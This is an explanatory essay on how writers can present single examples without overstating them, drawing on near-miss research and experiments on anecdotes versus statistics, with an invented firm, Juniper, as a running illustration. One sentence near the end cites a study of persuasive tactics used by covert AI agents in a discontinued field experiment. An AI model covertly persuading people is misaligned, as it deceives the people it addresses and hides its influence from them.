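Gerring advises writers to say which of their claims apply only to the case they studied and which apply to other cases, and to specify those cases. A study of France is probably better evidence about Europe than about the world. The title of Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* suggests a theory of how all governments make decisions, but its subtitle, *Explaining the Cuban Missile Crisis*, suggests a much narrower subject. Gerring also observes that the case study makes sense only if cases are somewhat alike. Studying one case would teach us nothing about the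 rest if every case were unique, and it would not matter which one we studied if they were all the same.

### When there are hardly any cases

Sometimes there are too few cases for any of this. By one count that Gerring uses, the world has had only about 13 social revolutions. A new airline may never have had a crash. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses how organisations in this position can learn by studying near misses, which are events that almost became accidents, and by simulating histories that never happened.

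Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents and do much less harm. *Categorizing errors in high-reliability organizations* describes them as early warnings that let industries such as aviation and nuclear power find weaknesses before anyone is hurt. An airline that has completed 10,000 flights without a collision can rule out only risks above about 3 in 10,000 flights. If it has also recorded 40 near misses, and knows that one near miss in a hundred ends in a collision, it can estimate the risk at 1 in 25,000 flights. But it cannot learn that proportion from its own flights, because none ended in a collision. If the true proportion is one in a thousand, the risk is 1 in 250,000.

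People can also disagree about what a near miss means. A near collision between two aircraft shows that collisions are a real danger, but also that the crew or the equipment could prevent one. The shuttle's engineers and managers disagreed in much the same way about the damaged O-rings. March and colleagues point out that organisations need to agree on what an event means and also interpret it correctly. These aims can conflict, since a group may find it easier to agree on a reassuring mistake. March and colleagues warn that the methods they describe guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge, and may not improve an organisation's performance or even help it survive.

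*Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a study of nurses at one large Chinese hospital, found that learning from near misses was much harder than expected. It suggests that other large Chinese hospitals may have the same problems, because their staff deal with near misses in similar ways. The researchers advise caution in generalising, however, because they examined only one hospital and relied on what people remembered.

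Simulated histories can mislead in a different way, by looking like a large sample. The shop owner could build a computer model of Alder, run it 1,000 times with fixed salaries, and find that profit rose in 900 of the runs. That 90 percent would describe the model, and running it 100,000 times would make the figure more precise but no more likely to be true of real shops. Simulations are more useful for finding things to check. If an airline's simulator shows that two minor faults would together disable the brakes, engineers can test the brakes on a real aircraft.

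## Presenting an example without overstating it

Even a true story with an honest caveat can leave readers believing too much. In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett tested one such caveat in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*. They gave people a vivid story about a woman on welfare. Changing Minds' *Biased sampling* says they told one group that she was typical of people on welfare, told another that she was not, and told a third nothing about how typical she was. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* says that the woman in the story abused the welfare system, and that the story made attitudes to welfare less favourable whether people had heard she was typical or untypical.

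The researchers had said that most welfare recipients were not like her, so her case was hardly a reason to think worse of welfare in general.

### Five companies and two opposite lessons

*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) tested stronger caveats and asked people to bet on their conclusions. The 1,317 participants chose between two unnamed startup founders, a college graduate and a college dropout. They would win a dollar if their founder's company became a "unicorn", a startup worth more than $1 billion.

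Before betting, some participants saw five unicorns with founders who had graduated, others saw five with founders who had dropped out, and a third group saw no examples. Both lists used the same five companies, which was possible because each company had at least one founder who had graduated and one who had dropped out. At Spotify, for instance, Martin Lorentzon had graduated and Daniel Ek had dropped out.

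The participants who saw examples also read that many unicorns had the other kind of founder. The researchers analysed only the answers of people who had shown they understood this and who knew that the two founders in the bet would come from a representative database.

| Examples shown | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" | Share of explanations that favoured the graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
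| Five graduates | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| None | 47% | 74% | 49% |
| Five dropouts | 32% | 78% | 38% |

The researchers had given no reason why either kind of founder should do better, so the participants supplied their own. Some wrote that graduating takes persistence, and others that dropouts are more creative. People who saw no examples were more likely to offer a causal explanation (66 percent) than those shown graduates (49 percent) or dropouts (32 percent). The examples mainly affected which kind of founder people favoured in their explanations.

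Lifchits and colleagues show that participants should have ignored the examples. Five hand-picked founders can't show whether dropouts are more common among successful founders than among founders in general, which is the kind of comparison that matters here, as in the study of smokers.

A choice between two bets can exaggerate a small change of mind, especially when people start out almost evenly divided, so the researchers also measured confidence on a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate). The difference was large, with an average of 45 among people who had seen graduates and −21 among people who had seen dropouts.

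The experiment shows that the caveats didn't help enough, but it can't show whether they helped at all, because it had no group that saw the examples without them. Lifchits and colleagues cite earlier studies in which prompting people to think about the evidence they had not seen reduced this kind of error.

### When a story outweighs the numbers

These experiments share the weakness of relying on single examples, with one woman standing for all vivid cases and startup founders for all success stories. A contributor to *Commentaries and Rejoinder on* Klein et al. (2014), a discussion of a large project to replicate psychology experiments, complains that psychologists take care to sample people but often let a single vignette represent a whole class. Lifchits and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only success stories.

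A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, is less exposed to this problem. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers that compared the persuasive effects of anecdotes and statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the outcome would affect them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low.

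People don't always take more care over the evidence when more is at stake. In an earlier working paper, *Involved but Inaccurate*, three of the same researchers (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014) asked 293 people to choose car insurance for a long trip abroad. One policy had better customer satisfaction ratings, but a colleague's experience favoured the other. Making the decision matter more to people reduced their reliance on the colleague's story, but making it matter more by making them feel vulnerable increased it. A manager reading about remote work may therefore give the statistics more weight than an employee who is afraid of losing the right to work at home would.

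A newer meta-analysis, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), found that stories significantly increased people's sense of risk and intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances. This doesn't make stories inherently misleading. The 2014 paper mentions a study in which personal accounts did more than statistics to persuade people to change risky sexual behaviour. The accounts and the statistics supported the same conclusion, so readers who were moved by the accounts still reached the right one.

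### What people remember the next day

Examples can also explain a mechanism and expose gaps in a theory in ways that statistics cannot. Someone who believes that people work best at home because nobody interrupts them may not have thought about new employees who need to interrupt colleagues with questions. One new employee's account of waiting all morning for an answer makes the problem easy to understand, even if it turns out to be rare.

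People also remember examples better. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, told 985 people about three imaginary products and asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. Without further information, the best answer was 50 percent. For one product, participants then got a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they got one randomly selected review with a story attached. In one story, a rude waiter served a customer stale fish, and the customer swore never to return. For the third, they got no further information. The researchers asked for the estimates again a day later.

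| Information | Average change in the estimate at once | Average change still present a day later | Remembered correctly a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |

"Remembered correctly" means people recalled whether they had received a story or a statistic and whether it was good or bad news. The 2024 version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* reports that a statistic's effect faded by 73 percent in a day, and a story's by 32 percent.

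This is awkward for a writer who tells a story in favour of a claim and then adds a statistic against it. If the two effects add up, the average reader finishes the article 2.3 points less inclined to believe the claim (20.6 − 18.3), but by the next day is 6.7 points more inclined to believe it (12.3 − 5.6). These figures are only a rough guide, because nobody in the experiment received both a story and a statistic about the same product.

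Graeber and colleagues also found a possible remedy. When they asked people who had received a statistic to imagine a typical review, the statistic's effect lasted longer, though it was no larger at first. A writer can therefore choose a vivid case that agrees with the statistic, so that a reader who remembers only the case will still have roughly the right idea.

### One result at five strengths

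Suppose Juniper, an invented firm that settles insurance claims, ended remote work in January, and by June its output had risen 12 percent. A writer could use this example to support conclusions of very different strength.

| Strength | What the writer could say | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | "A firm can end remote work and see its output rise." | Records showing that staff returned to the office and that output rose, measured in the same way before and after |
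| This may have helped | "Ending remote work may have helped Juniper, because new staff got answers sooner." | Signs that the mechanism operated, such as a log showing shorter waits for answers |
| This caused that here | "Ending remote work raised Juniper's output." | An estimate of what output would have been if remote work had continued, and evidence against the main rival explanations |
| This usually happens | "Ending remote work usually raises output at firms that settle claims." | Results from many such firms, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and from similar firms that stayed remote |
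| This works | "Ending remote work works." | Evidence from all the kinds of firm that readers might run, showing that the gains exceed costs such as rent and resignations |

Even the first version needs care, because "output" could mean output per employee or total output. Suppose Juniper had 100 employees who settled an average of 50 claims a week each, and the firm now reports an average of 56, a rise of 12 percent. But suppose 20 people resigned rather than return to the office, and that they had settled only 26 claims a week each, while the other 80 had always settled 56. Then nobody is working faster. Output per employee has risen because the slower workers left, much as average wages in the Miami survey could fall without anybody taking a pay cut. Total output has fallen from 5,000 claims a week to 4,480.

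Now suppose that nobody resigned and output did rise by 12 percent. For the third version, the writer needs to know how much output would have changed anyway. If Juniper has a second office that stayed remote, and output there rose by 9 percent after both offices got new software, the best estimate of the effect is about 3 percentage points. "Ending remote work raised output by 12 percent" would then overstate the effect fourfold. The writer can still report the 12 percent rise, as long as the sentence doesn't say what caused it.

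The fifth version is the shortest and the hardest to check, because it omits what ending remote work is supposed to achieve. A reader might take it to mean higher profit, but a firm that gains 3 percent in output and has to rent a larger office could easily lose money.

A writer whose evidence supports the second version should write that one. Writing the fifth and adding "results may vary" is much riskier, since the caveats did little to protect the people who bet on founders.

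### What to print beside the example

A short paragraph is enough to tell readers what they need to judge an example: how the writer found it, how many cases the writer looked at, a case that went the other way, and the best rival explanation.

> We heard about Juniper from a company that rents out offices. We contacted all 12 of its clients that had ended remote work, and nine replied, including Juniper. Output per employee had risen at four, fallen at three and hardly changed at two. At Maple, which also settles claims, it fell 5 percent after several experienced people resigned. At Juniper, 20 of the 100 employees left, so output per employee may have risen only because the slower ones had gone.

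Readers learn from the first sentence that whoever supplied the example had something to gain from it. The count shows how ordinary Juniper's result is, which readers could not tell from the story. It also shows that three firms did not reply and that all 12 were clients of a company that rents out offices, so even the full list may not represent firms in general. A writer who looked at only one firm can say so.

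Readers will probably remember Maple's story longer than the count. But a contrary case can also mislead if it appears without the count. If output had risen at eight firms and fallen at one, telling one story about a rise and one about the fall would make the evidence look evenly divided.

The rival explanation a writer mentions should be the one that worries them most. Readers can check a specific explanation such as "twenty people left" by asking how many claims those people used to settle, whereas "other factors may have played a part" gives them nothing to check because it is true of every example.

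The best place for this paragraph is next to the example, or even before it. If Juniper appears on the first page and the other eight firms appear in an appendix, readers may never see the appendix, and anyone who quotes the article will probably quote the first page.

### Spotting an illustration presented as proof

When a writer has left all this out, a reader can still check what claim the example is used to support. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of the persuasive tactics that covert AI agents used in a discontinued field experiment, counted a personal story as a misuse only if it supported a claim about how common or probable something is. By that rule, "I get more done in the office" would be acceptable, but adding "so that is how it works for everyone" would make it a misuse.

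The researchers also accused someone of replacing a hard question with an easy one only when they could identify both questions. In an article about Juniper, the hard question might be how often ending remote work raises output, and the easy one might be whether Juniper's story makes sense. A writer who asks the first question but answers only the second is using the story in place of evidence.

News writers can make the same jump as the trade magazine's article on Alder. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a guide to types of bias in the news, quotes a writer who found it remarkable "how quickly Americans abroad sensed a change of mood" in 2008. The next sentence supports this with jubilant messages that expatriates posted on Facebook on election night. There is no mention of Americans abroad who were disappointed or posted nothing. The messages would have been enough to support a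 narrower claim, such as "Some Americans abroad celebrated on Facebook."

Another check is to cross out the story and see what evidence for the general claim remains. If an article uses Juniper as an illustration, it should still describe a survey or an experiment. If only the claim is left, the writer was using the story as proof.

A reader can also ask whether the same case could have illustrated the opposite claim, just as Spotify could illustrate a claim about either graduates or dropouts. If 20 people resigned from Juniper, one newspaper could accurately report that output per employee rose 12 percent after the firm ended remote work, and another that total output fell 10 percent.
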